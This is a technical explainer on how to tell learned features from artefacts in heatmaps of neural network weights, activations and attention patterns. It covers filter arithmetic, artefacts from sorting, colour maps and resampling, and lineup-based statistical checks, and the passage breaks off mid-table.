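# Reading visual patterns in neural network weights and activations: how to tell a learned feature from an artefact

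## What a heatmap of a network shows and what people claim from it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, often billions of them, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Reading the numbers one by one reveals little, so researchers draw them as heatmaps, which are grids where the colour of each cell represents one number. Heatmaps of networks often contain visible patterns, such as stripes, blobs, a bright diagonal, or small shapes nested inside larger ones. Sometimes a pattern appears because the network has learned to detect structure of that kind in its input, but people can easily draw that conclusion when it is wrong.

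The practice is part of what people now call mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its modern form to 2014 work by Zeiler and Fergus. Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what AlexNet, an image classifier, had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Edge-like filters are still the best-known picture of this sort, and they are a good test case later in this report.

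### Weights, activations and attention patterns

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, such as a photograph, so they change from one input to the next.

A convolution filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image. At each stop the network multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products, and the sum is one activation. Here is a filter of nine weights:

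| left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

Now take a grey image five pixels high and six wide, black (0) in its left three columns and bright (9) in its right three. The filter fits into four places across and three down, which gives twelve activations:

| 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
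| 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

Where all the pixels under the filter are equally bright, the −1s cancel the 1s. Where the filter straddles the boundary, they don't cancel, and the sum is 3 × 9 = 27. Both grids show vertical stripes when drawn in colour, but the stripes in the weights would be there whatever the image, while the stripe in the activations is there because this image has an edge.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains why most pictures of weights come from a network's first layer. First-layer filters connect directly to the red, green and blue channels of the image, so each can be viewed as a tiny colour picture. A deeper filter takes input from many channels, and its weights mean little until one knows what those channels respond to.

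*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design used in most language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and moves information between them with attention heads. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score one token against another, the head multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the token receives a mix of the values in those shares. The head's attention pattern is the full grid of shares, softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold all the queries and keys.

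Suppose that for the token "sat" the scores against "the", "cat" and "sat" are 0, 1.8 and 1.1. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 1, 6.0 and 3.0, and divides by the total. With scores of 0 and 1.1 for "cat", the whole pattern is:

| attention from | to "the" | to "cat" | to "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "sat" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The zeros come from the causal mask, which stops a language model from attending to later tokens. Every such model has that empty triangle, trained or not. Even a head that spreads its attention equally over the available tokens produces a visible pattern. Its rows contain shares of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, so the heatmap has a bright corner that fades downwards.

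### The same numbers as amounts of waves

A list of numbers normally gives the value at each position. We can also write the list as amounts of chosen patterns, such as long waves, short local waves (wavelets), or principal components (the directions in which a set of data varies most). The chosen set of patterns is called a basis, and a heatmap of the amounts is a coefficient map. The mathematician Alfréd Haar introduced the simplest wavelet in 1909, and its amounts can be computed using only averages and differences.

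Start with 3, 5, 4, 4, 12, 10, 11, 15. Take the numbers in pairs and write down each pair's average (4, 4, 11, 13) and half the difference between its first and second member (−1, 0, 1, −2). The half-differences are the fine detail. Do the same to the four averages, which gives new averages of 4 and 12 and half-differences of 0 and −1. One more round gives an average of 8 and a half-difference of −4. A coefficient map stretches each coarse amount over all the places that it covers:

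| | places 1–2 | places 3–4 | places 5–6 | places 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overall average | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| half against half | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| pair against pair | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| neighbour against neighbour | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The eight distinct coefficients preserve all the information in the original eight numbers. For example, the first number of the signal can be recovered as 8 − 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. Software usually rescales each level by a constant, which changes the colours but not the reasoning. The map makes the main change in this signal, the jump between its left and right halves, easier to see by representing it with one large coefficient.

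It can also mislead. Any eight numbers, even dice rolls, produce this layout of wide cells above narrow ones, because the nesting comes from the transform. Large coefficients at several levels also don't necessarily mean that the data has structure at several scales. The signal 4, 4, 4, 4, 12, 12, 12, 12 contains one step and has one nonzero detail coefficient, at the coarsest level. If the step moves one place to the left, the signal still has only one step but now has three nonzero detail coefficients: −3 at the coarsest level, −2 at the middle one and −4 at the finest.

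### Positional encodings

Attention compares tokens by their content, regardless of their order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that in a transformer with no positional signal, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. The word "bites" would get the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Convolution filters avoid this problem because they have a left and a right side, so they capture relative position within their own width. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) draws this contrast.

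A positional encoding gives a transformer the position of each token or image patch. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to the token embeddings, with wavelengths from about 6 positions to about 63,000. Language models now generally use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates at fixed frequencies. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out that the causal mask provides some position information without any encoding, because it treats early and late tokens differently. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed the encodings from finished models and kept their performance after a short further round of training. Most transformers, though, contain waves of many lengths by design, before they have learned anything about language, so a wave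 pattern in a heatmap may not be a learned feature.

### What counts as a learned feature

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element extracted by a helper network called a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit. All four are parts of the model, but elsewhere the word means a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues for keeping the two senses apart.

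In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" seemed too loose, since it includes odd mixtures like cat-plus-car. "A property that humans understand" seemed too narrow, since a network might learn a chemical structure that chemists haven't named yet. They leaned towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use a testable definition, in which a feature's activation must predict a concept and causally affect how the model treats that concept.

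For judging pictures, it helps to keep that causal requirement and add one about origin. A learned feature is then a property of the input that the network represents because of training and that affects the network's output. Multi-resolution features are a set of learned features that respond to the same kind of structure at several distinct scales in space or time, such as filters for edges 3, 12 and 48 pixels across. An edge detector in an early layer and a dog-snout detector in a late one would not qualify, because a snout is a different kind of structure from an edge as well as a larger one.

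### Five claims from one picture

A single striped heatmap may have to support any of these:

- The pattern is in the numbers.
- Training put it there.
- It reflects the content of the input and not its position.
- The network uses it.
- It spans several scales.

Someone who says "the network has learned multi-resolution features" is making all five claims at once. Some of them can be true while others are false, as is the case for first-layer image filters.

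AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest of 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe its first layer, which has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The filters all started as random noise. After training, some look like short stripes at various angles and others like coloured blobs. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls these filters oriented edge and frequency detectors and colour-opponent blobs.

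To show that the stripes are in the numbers, researchers fit a formula and report how well it fits. The usual choice is the Gabor function, which *GaborNet* (2019) defines as a sine wave multiplied by a Gaussian bell curve. It looks like a few stripes that fade out. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to first-layer filters and kept the 48 that correlated best. That is fine for studying Gabor-like filters, but learning how common they are also requires the scores of the other filters. Some patterns are also hard to see by eye. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) found that first-layer filters, taken together, line up with the principal components of small image patches, and that this is "visually non-obvious" in any single filter.

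Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found that training gives the first layer of VGG11, a standard classifier, a consistent pattern of sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. They measured this pattern as a profile of how strongly the whole layer responds to each principal component of image patches. If w₁ to w_K are the filters and uᵢ is the i-th component, the squared response is the average of (w·uᵢ)² over the filters. They trained the network on three sets of images. Trained profiles from different random starts correlated with each other at 0.97 to 0.99, but hardly correlated with untrained ones (averages between −0.18 and −0.04).

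The task seems to have had little effect on this profile, though. When Chowers and Weiss assigned the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them, the profile still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the one from true labels. They analysed a simplified network and traced the profile to the statistics of the image patches, the learning rate and the number of training steps. The measure pools all the filters, so these results apply to the layer's preferred level of detail and do not explain the edge shapes of individual filters.

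A convolutional network applies the same filter weights across the whole image, so a given patch of pixels produces the same activation wherever it appears. We therefore don't need an experiment to rule out an effect of position. This guarantee comes from the architecture and doesn't extend to other kinds of heatmap. In a transformer, for example, a striped attention pattern may depend only on the order of the words.

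The weakest part of the popular reading is the claim that the network uses the pattern. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the rest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, deep networks trained this way performed almost as well as fully trained ones, apparently because the later layers learned to compensate. The task therefore doesn't require edge-like filters. An ordinary trained network may still use the ones it has, since its later layers developed together with them. Finding out requires an ablation, which means altering the filters in the trained network and seeing how the output changes. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers made its performance worse, but that result shows the value of the whole layer and doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern in its filters.

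A claim that a network learned filters at several scales would require separate groups of filters, one for each scale. The profile that Chowers and Weiss measured has a single peak at intermediate detail and falls off towards both coarse and fine detail. An average over filters could hide separate groups, but many successful networks have first-layer filters only 3 pixels wide, which leaves little room for them. Different scales can also be present before training. The *GaborNet* design initialises its first layer with Gabor functions whose frequencies differ by factors of √2, so a range of scales in the trained filters would not show that the network learned them. The operational test, which belongs with the design of the comparison, should specify how far apart scales must be to count as distinct.

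### What a wrong reading costs

Someone who misreads a heatmap ends up with a false account of what the model computes and makes false predictions from it. For example, first-layer filters have the same profile whether the network is trained on random labels or real ones, and freezing them at random values does not hurt accuracy. Someone who thought the filters took their form because it helps to tell objects apart would have predicted the opposite in both cases.

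People can make the same mistake with attention patterns. After inspecting examples, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that many heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences. They were prudent to write "appear", since Barez and colleagues recount a later dispute over whether attention patterns explain a model's output. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that some methods for making saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels a classification is most sensitive to, are insensitive to the model's parameters. A map that stays the same when the parameters change cannot explain what they do. This matters most where people plan to act on the explanation. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability to make AI systems safe.

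## Choosing what to plot and how to draw it

Drawing a heatmap requires deciding which numbers to plot, how to arrange the rows and columns, which colours stand for which values, and how to fit the grid into the available pixels. Each of these decisions can produce stripes or blobs that aren't in the network, or hide real structure.

### Which numbers to plot

For filters beyond the first layer, *Visualizing Weights* suggests compressing the many input channels into three groups and showing the groups as red, green and blue. This is a quick way to find patterns that need explaining. For example, in networks that average over the whole image after their last convolution, the filters in the last few layers are all made up of horizontal bands. Because the bands appear in every neuron in these layers and go with a design choice, they are weak evidence that any of those neurons detects horizontal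 patterns in the image.

Researchers multiply the weight matrices between layers to see how an early neuron influences one several layers later. The products, called expanded weights, can make a rule easier to see, but they leave out the nonlinear steps between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose detector A has a weight of +1 for fine texture on the left and −1 for fine texture on the right, detector B has the opposite weights, and neuron C adds their outputs. The expanded weights from left-hand and right-hand texture to C are both 1 − 1 = 0. In the actual network, texture only on the left gives A a value of 1 and B a value of −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so C receives 1. C therefore responds to a texture boundary in either direction, even though its expanded weights are zero. *Visualizing Weights* describes boundary detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1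 whose expanded weights cancel out in this way.

Expanded weights across many layers also tend to form smooth, rounded shapes, and it isn't clear what these mean. Some of the roundness arises because central inputs have more routes to the output than inputs at the edge. With three layers of filters 3 pixels wide, each output depends on seven input positions in a row, which reach it by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes respectively. Even if all the weights were random, the expanded weight at the centre would typically be √7, or about 2.6, times as large as the one at the edge.

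For an attention head, it is safer to plot the product of the query and key weights than either set alone. An attention score is a query times a key, so multiplying a head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes the heatmap of the query weights ten times brighter. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the weights can still be rescaled this way in models with RoPE. However, RoPE inserts a rotation between the two matrices that depends on the distance between the tokens, so there is a different product for each distance (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026, *Functional Equivalence in Attention*).

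A bright band of rows in a plot of raw query weights is not enough to show that a head is specialised, because the head could compute the same function with dim queries and bright keys. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) interprets such bands as a sign of head-specific structure, possibly specialised attention. The heads may well be specialised, and the paper uses ablations to support its separate claim about persistent channels between layers.

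When plotting activations, one has to choose what to average over. A unit that outputs +5 for half the inputs and −5 for the other half has a mean of zero, so it looks inactive. Averaging over many unrelated texts also removes most of the effect of their content and keeps whatever is the same across texts, including any effect of position.

### Large weights that do nothing

A network usually represents more features than it has neurons, so many of its neurons help represent several features at once. A bright cell in a plot of such a neuron's weights could relate to any of those features. Researchers can rewrite the weights as connections between features, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large values can still mislead.

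Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to get about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which links one interpretable item to another, such as an input token to a possible next token. All the links pass through only 256 numbers per token, so the network can't set each one independently, and some are large by accident. The largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers call this an interference weight, meaning one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

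Each weight received two scores. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the model's prediction error rises when the weight is removed. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model reliably overrode its effect. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the error by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38.

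In one of their examples, a feature that responds to newlines in code has its largest positive weights from token positions. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. A heatmap of the weights would still suggest that the feature tracks position.

Large weights can be helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters and on the Chinese full stop. But helpful and misleading weights look equally convincing in a heatmap. The model is tiny, and the full measurements are impractical for large models, so nobody knows how common misleading weights are in those.

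### Principal components shown as colours

Another popular picture shows the first three principal components of a set of activations as red, green and blue. It often contains smooth waves, which can come from the method.

Imagine eight places in a ring with an independent random number at each. Replace every number with the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, and rescale so that each place has a variance of 1. The numbers are still noise, but neighbours now have a correlation of 0.5. Over many repetitions, the principal components are a constant and then waves with k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 periods around the ring. The variance along each is 1 + cos(2πk/8):

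| periods around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| variance | 2 | 1.71 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

These are known as phantom oscillations, after a 2023 paper by Shinn. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that smooth variation over time or space is enough to produce them. Small misalignments can do the same. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of many neurons with the same bump-shaped response z(t), each shifted by a small time τ. Since z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), the data look like a mixture of the bump and its slope, and a second component appears although there is only one signal. In genetics, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) note in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that local similarity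 between populations creates periodic shapes in these maps, which people can mistake for traces of migrations.

Phantom oscillations are especially misleading as evidence for a multi-resolution claim because each component has its own frequency, so waves of three lengths can look like features at three scales. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) considered this possibility for a network trained on nuclear physics, and argued that the network's components had richer structure than noise would produce. The first two components of the network's representation of proton numbers included a split between even and odd numbers. This supports the argument, because an even-odd split is the fastest possible alternation, and smoothness alone would put it last, as in the table.

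### Images optimised to excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts from a noisy image and adjusts it to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. *Visualizing Weights* uses these images to label a deep filter's input channels, so a misleading image would lead readers to misinterpret the weights.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished natural photographs from feature visualisations and sent the two along different paths. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

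Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1, and that result matters more because few people will have to deal with a sabotaged network. They compared the activations from photographs of a class, such as cats, with those from the feature visualisation for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation's activations were about as similar to those from the cat photographs as activations from unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose in the last third. They also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing which images excite it most and least doesn't guarantee that you can predict even whether its response to a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. They recommend using feature visualisation for exploration rather than confirmation. For example, an optimised image with stripes at two scales is a reason to test the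 unit on real images with stripes at those scales.

### Which axes have a meaningful order

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap neurons 3 and 7 along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the heatmap looks different. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such changes. The table combines some of them with Tran and colleagues' results on attention.

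| axis | is the order meaningful? | what can change while the function stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| pixels, token positions, layers | yes | – |
| neurons or channels in a hidden layer | no | their order; also their scale with ReLU, or their sign with tanh |
| heads in an attention layer | no | their order |
| query and key coordinates, no RoPE | no | any invertible mixing of the coordinates |
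| query and key coordinates, with RoPE | yes, in pairs from fast to slow rotation | rotation and scaling within each pair |
| value coordinates | no | any invertible mixing, with or without RoPE |

A shape that spreads over neighbouring neurons is suspicious, because neurons normally start from independent random weights and nothing in ordinary training makes neuron 41 resemble neuron 40. If a blob covers forty neurons in a row, somebody has probably sorted them, or they belong to a block such as the 64 coordinates of one attention head. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) warns that lists of a model's most important hidden units also depend on the numbering, so two lists are comparable only under a fixed convention.

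Heatmaps of a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to, often have a few very bright columns. In theory, no single coordinate should stand out, because one can rotate the stream, which mixes all its coordinates, and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. This works directly with a type of normalisation called RMSNorm, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the rewriting needed for the older LayerNorm.

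Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied these columns in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The researchers measured these with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. The kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Rotating a whole model barely changed its error. Models trained with random rotations built in also performed as well as the original, although their residual streams had no outliers.

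Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Later work supports their suspicion. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that outlier channels grow quickly under Adam and stay much weaker under plain gradient descent. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that computed the same function at the start but had rotated query and key coordinates. The copies trained alike under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, 10,000 times further than copies that differed by a tiny random disturbance, and their query-key products ended up 56% apart.

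Training can produce a bright column that doesn't stand for anything in the input. Redrawing the activations after a random rotation shows whether a pattern depends on the choice of coordinates, but not whether it is real. In a hidden layer, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful, so a rotation would scramble a real feature.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates value coordinates to suppress outliers and make a model easier to compress. Such a rotation can make a heatmap of the value weights look quite different, although the rotation itself doesn't change the model's output.

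### Sorting the rows

When an axis has no natural order, researchers often sort it to bring out structure, but sorting can also make noise look structured. For example, if 100 rows each contain 50 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the row means have a standard deviation of 1/√50 ≈ 0.141. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so when the rows are sorted from highest mean to lowest, the top ten average about 1.755 × 0.141 ≈ 0.25 and the bottom ten about −0.25. A heatmap of the sorted rows has a gradient from top to bottom, and blurring it along the rows makes the gradient more obvious.

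Sorting the rows by the position of their largest value has a stronger effect. The largest of 50 standard normal numbers is about 2.25 on average, so the sorted noise has a bright diagonal line. Neuroscientists sort this way to show that neurons fire in sequence. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* acknowledges that sorting can create sequences in random data, but reports that its bands of activity did not appear in shuffled data. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* repeated its analysis after shifting the recorded times at random. The order of the neurons in trials with a 10-second delay then no longer predicted their order in trials with a 5-second delay.

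A simple remedy is to choose the order using one part of the data and plot another part. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* sorted its neurons using 50 trials and plotted the other 235. With a network's activations, one can sort the units using one set of inputs and plot their activations on a new set. There is no second sample of the weights, but one can sort the rows using half of the columns and plot the other half. In the example with random numbers, the gradient would then disappear. If some gradient remains in a real network, a statistical test can show whether it is larger than chance would produce.

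### Colours

Plotting software usually spreads its colours evenly between the smallest and largest values, so a single outlier can make all the other values look almost the same colour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the values between −1 and 1 share 2% of the colours, or about 5 shades out of 256.

Real outliers can be much larger than that. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) defines a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports maximum sizes of about 2,000 in a small image transformer, 6,000 in a GPT model and 15,000 in the image classifier ResNet18. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found about 8,000 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. On a shared scale from −8,000 to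 8,000, each of the 256 shades would cover 62.5 units, so the entire Llama panel would have only two shades and a reader might conclude that Llama had no structure.

The usual solution is to set the colour limits at a percentile, such as the 99th percentile of absolute values, and give every cell beyond them the end colour. The author should say how many cells this affects, because the outliers may be important to how the network works. Outliers also distort principal components, and changing the colours doesn't correct that. In models with very large activations, *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two components could account for 50 to 90% of the variance, so a plot of the first few components may mostly show the outliers.

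Panels meant to be compared generally need a shared scale. If a trained network has values up to 1 and an untrained one has values up to 0.01, separate scales will make them look equally vivid. But a shared scale only helps when the sizes are comparable, as attention shares are between heads. Raw query weights generally can't be compared this way, because multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant leaves its attention unchanged.

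A diverging colour map works well for numbers that can be positive or negative. It has a neutral colour such as white at zero and a different colour on each side. The author has to set white to zero by hand. If the values run from −1 to 3 and the software puts white in the middle of that range, white stands for 1, and a weight of +0.5 gets the colour meant for negative numbers.

Rainbow colour maps create edges that aren't in the data. Their colours run from blue through cyan, green and yellow to red, and the standard formula for screen brightness gives these colours values of 0.07, 0.79, 0.72, 0.93 and 0.21. A steady increase from left to right therefore has bright lines at cyan and yellow. A wave passes through both colours on the way up and on the way down, which gives four bright lines per wavelength. In a coefficient map or an attention pattern, these lines look like structure at a second,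 finer scale. A colour map that gets steadily lighter avoids this problem.

### Fitting the grid into pixels

Many heatmaps have more columns than the screen has pixels across. With nearest-neighbour resampling, the software draws one column for each pixel and drops the rest, which can turn a fine texture into coarse stripes.

Take a grid with 4,096 columns whose values repeat every four columns: bright, bright, dark, dark. Draw it 1,000 pixels wide. Each pixel moves 4,096/1,000 = 4.096 columns along the grid, which is one full repeat of the texture plus 0.096 of a column. The first few pixels therefore all land on the first column of a repeat. The small excess builds up until the pixels land on the second column, then the third:

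| pixels | column within the repeat | colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | first | bright |
| 11–20 | second | bright |
| 21–31 | third | dark |
| 32–41 | fourth | dark |
| 42 onwards | first again | bright |

The excess adds up to a full repeat after 4/0.096 = 41.7 pixels, or about 171 columns (41.7 × 4.096). The picture has 24 broad stripes that don't exist in the data, and the real texture has disappeared. In general, a texture with a frequency of f cycles per column, sampled s times per column, can appear at a frequency equal to the difference between f and s. Here the difference is 1/4 − 1,000/4,096 = 0.00586 cycles per column, which is one stripe every 1/0.00586, or about 171, columns.

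Redrawing the heatmap at another width reveals the false stripes. At 900 pixels they have a period of about 33 columns, and at 1,024 pixels they vanish, because every pixel lands on the same part of the texture. A real stripe 171 columns wide would stay the same. Averaging all the columns under each pixel reduces a false stripe from a wave of this period to about 2% of its original strength. Averaging also removes the real texture, so it helps to draw a small part of the grid with at least one pixel per column as well.

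Many programs can blend neighbouring cells when they enlarge an image, which turns an 11 by 11 grid of random numbers into soft, rounded blobs. Drawing each cell as a plain square prevents this.

### What the caption must state

- The quantity plotted, with its layer and head, any matrices multiplied together, and the token distance for a query-key product with RoPE.
- The number of inputs behind any average, and how the author chose the panels and from how many.
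- What each axis counts, whether its order is meaningful, and which data determined any sorting.
- The basis, and any centring, rescaling or rotation.
- The colour limits, whether the panels share them, which value has the neutral colour, and how many cells lie outside the limits.
- The size of the grid in cells and in pixels, and the method of resizing.

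## Checking that a pattern is in the numbers

Even a correctly drawn heatmap of random numbers contains streaks and clumps, and people underestimate how uneven chance looks. *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) shows nine histograms of simulated data, representing how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. Every accuracy was equally likely in the simulations, yet it is easy to tell stories about the histograms, such as that accuracy in one task peaks around 70%. A pattern noticed by eye should therefore be compared with a null, meaning what the same picture or measurement would give if the structure were absent.

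### Hiding the real heatmap among null plots

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a test called the lineup protocol, after the police lineup. The analyst generates 19 sets of null data, plots them exactly as the real data are plotted, and places the real plot at random among them. Someone who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data are no different from the null data, this person picks the real plot with probability 1/20, or 0.05.

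For a heatmap of weights, the 19 null plots could show the same weights in shuffled order. All 20 plots need the same colour limits and no labels that reveal which one is real. The analyst can act as the viewer, but only once and only before seeing the real heatmap.

More viewers give stronger evidence. If five people choose independently, the probability that exactly three pick the real plot by chance is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113. Four or five correct picks add another 0.00003, so the p-value for three or more is about 0.0012. For two or more it is 0.023. (Buja and colleagues print the formula with the inequality the wrong way round. The p-value is the probability of at least the observed number of correct picks.)

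Viewers who look at the same 20 panels are not fully independent, because a conspicuous blob in one panel draws the attention of all of them. The documentation of nullabor, a lineup package for the statistics software R, gives an example in which 4 out of 10 viewers pick the real plot. Treating the viewers as independent gives a p-value of 0.0010, but allowing for the dependence raises it to 0.0032. The 0.0012 above is too small for the same reason. If everyone judged alike, five viewers would provide no more evidence than one. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, developed a correction that allows for some null panels being more eye-catching than others.

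Researchers have mostly validated lineups on scatterplots. *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) found that viewers detected the effect of a single variable about as well as a standard t-test did, and much better when contaminated data violated the t-test's assumptions. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) reports 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups by 443 people. The plots showed the errors of regression models, most of which had a deliberate flaw. In the main comparison, viewers detected 32% of the flaws that produced a curve and 56% of those that produced an uneven spread, while conventional tests detected 69% and 76%. The conventional tests also detected all but one of the flaws that viewers detected. If viewers can pick the real plot out of a lineup, that is therefore good evidence of a pattern,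 but if they can't, there may still be a weak one.

The colours used in a heatmap affect how well people spot differences. Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people either picked the odd one out of four colour-coded plots or reported that there was none. Two people who were similarly able to see the differences could vary greatly in how readily they reported one. Making every viewer choose a panel removes this problem. On average, people spotted differences best with a rainbow colour map and worst with shades of blue. That doesn't make rainbow maps safe for reading the shape of a pattern, which is harder than noticing that two panels differ.

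Lineups take a lot of human work, so Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, trained a neural network to score the strength of the pattern in a plot. The network scores one plot at a time because giving it a whole lineup at once worked poorly in a pilot study. Its decisions agreed with those of human viewers in 67 to 68% of cases and with conventional tests in 80 to 86%. Li, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi*, released the network as software that compares the real plot's score with those of 100 null plots. The network was trained on scatterplots of regression errors, so heatmaps would need a new network.

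### Replacing the viewer with a number

One can also measure the pattern with a formula. Choose a statistic that is large when the pattern is strong, compute it for the real heatmap, and then compute it for B sets of null data. If b of the null values are at least as large as the real one, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The added 1s count the real heatmap. If the null is true, the real heatmap is one of B + 1 equivalent draws, and its value is equally likely to take any rank. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 draws and 0.001 for 999. With 100 draws, "p = 0" should be reported as p = 0.0099. In an example from the autovi software, the p-value is 0.0396, or 4/101, which corresponds to three of 100 null plots scoring at least as high as the real one.

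A common statistic for blobs and stripes is Moran's I, which measures whether neighbouring cells have similar values:

I = (N/W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here N is the number of cells, xᵢ is the value of cell i, and x̄ is the average of all cells. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if cells i and j count as neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. Positive values of the statistic mean neighbours tend to be alike, and negative values mean they tend to differ. Over random shuffles of the cells, the statistic averages −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero for a large grid.

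The result depends on which cells count as neighbours. Take a grid of 4 by 4 cells, half of them −1 and half +1:

| pattern | all cells that share a side | left-right neighbours only | up-down neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
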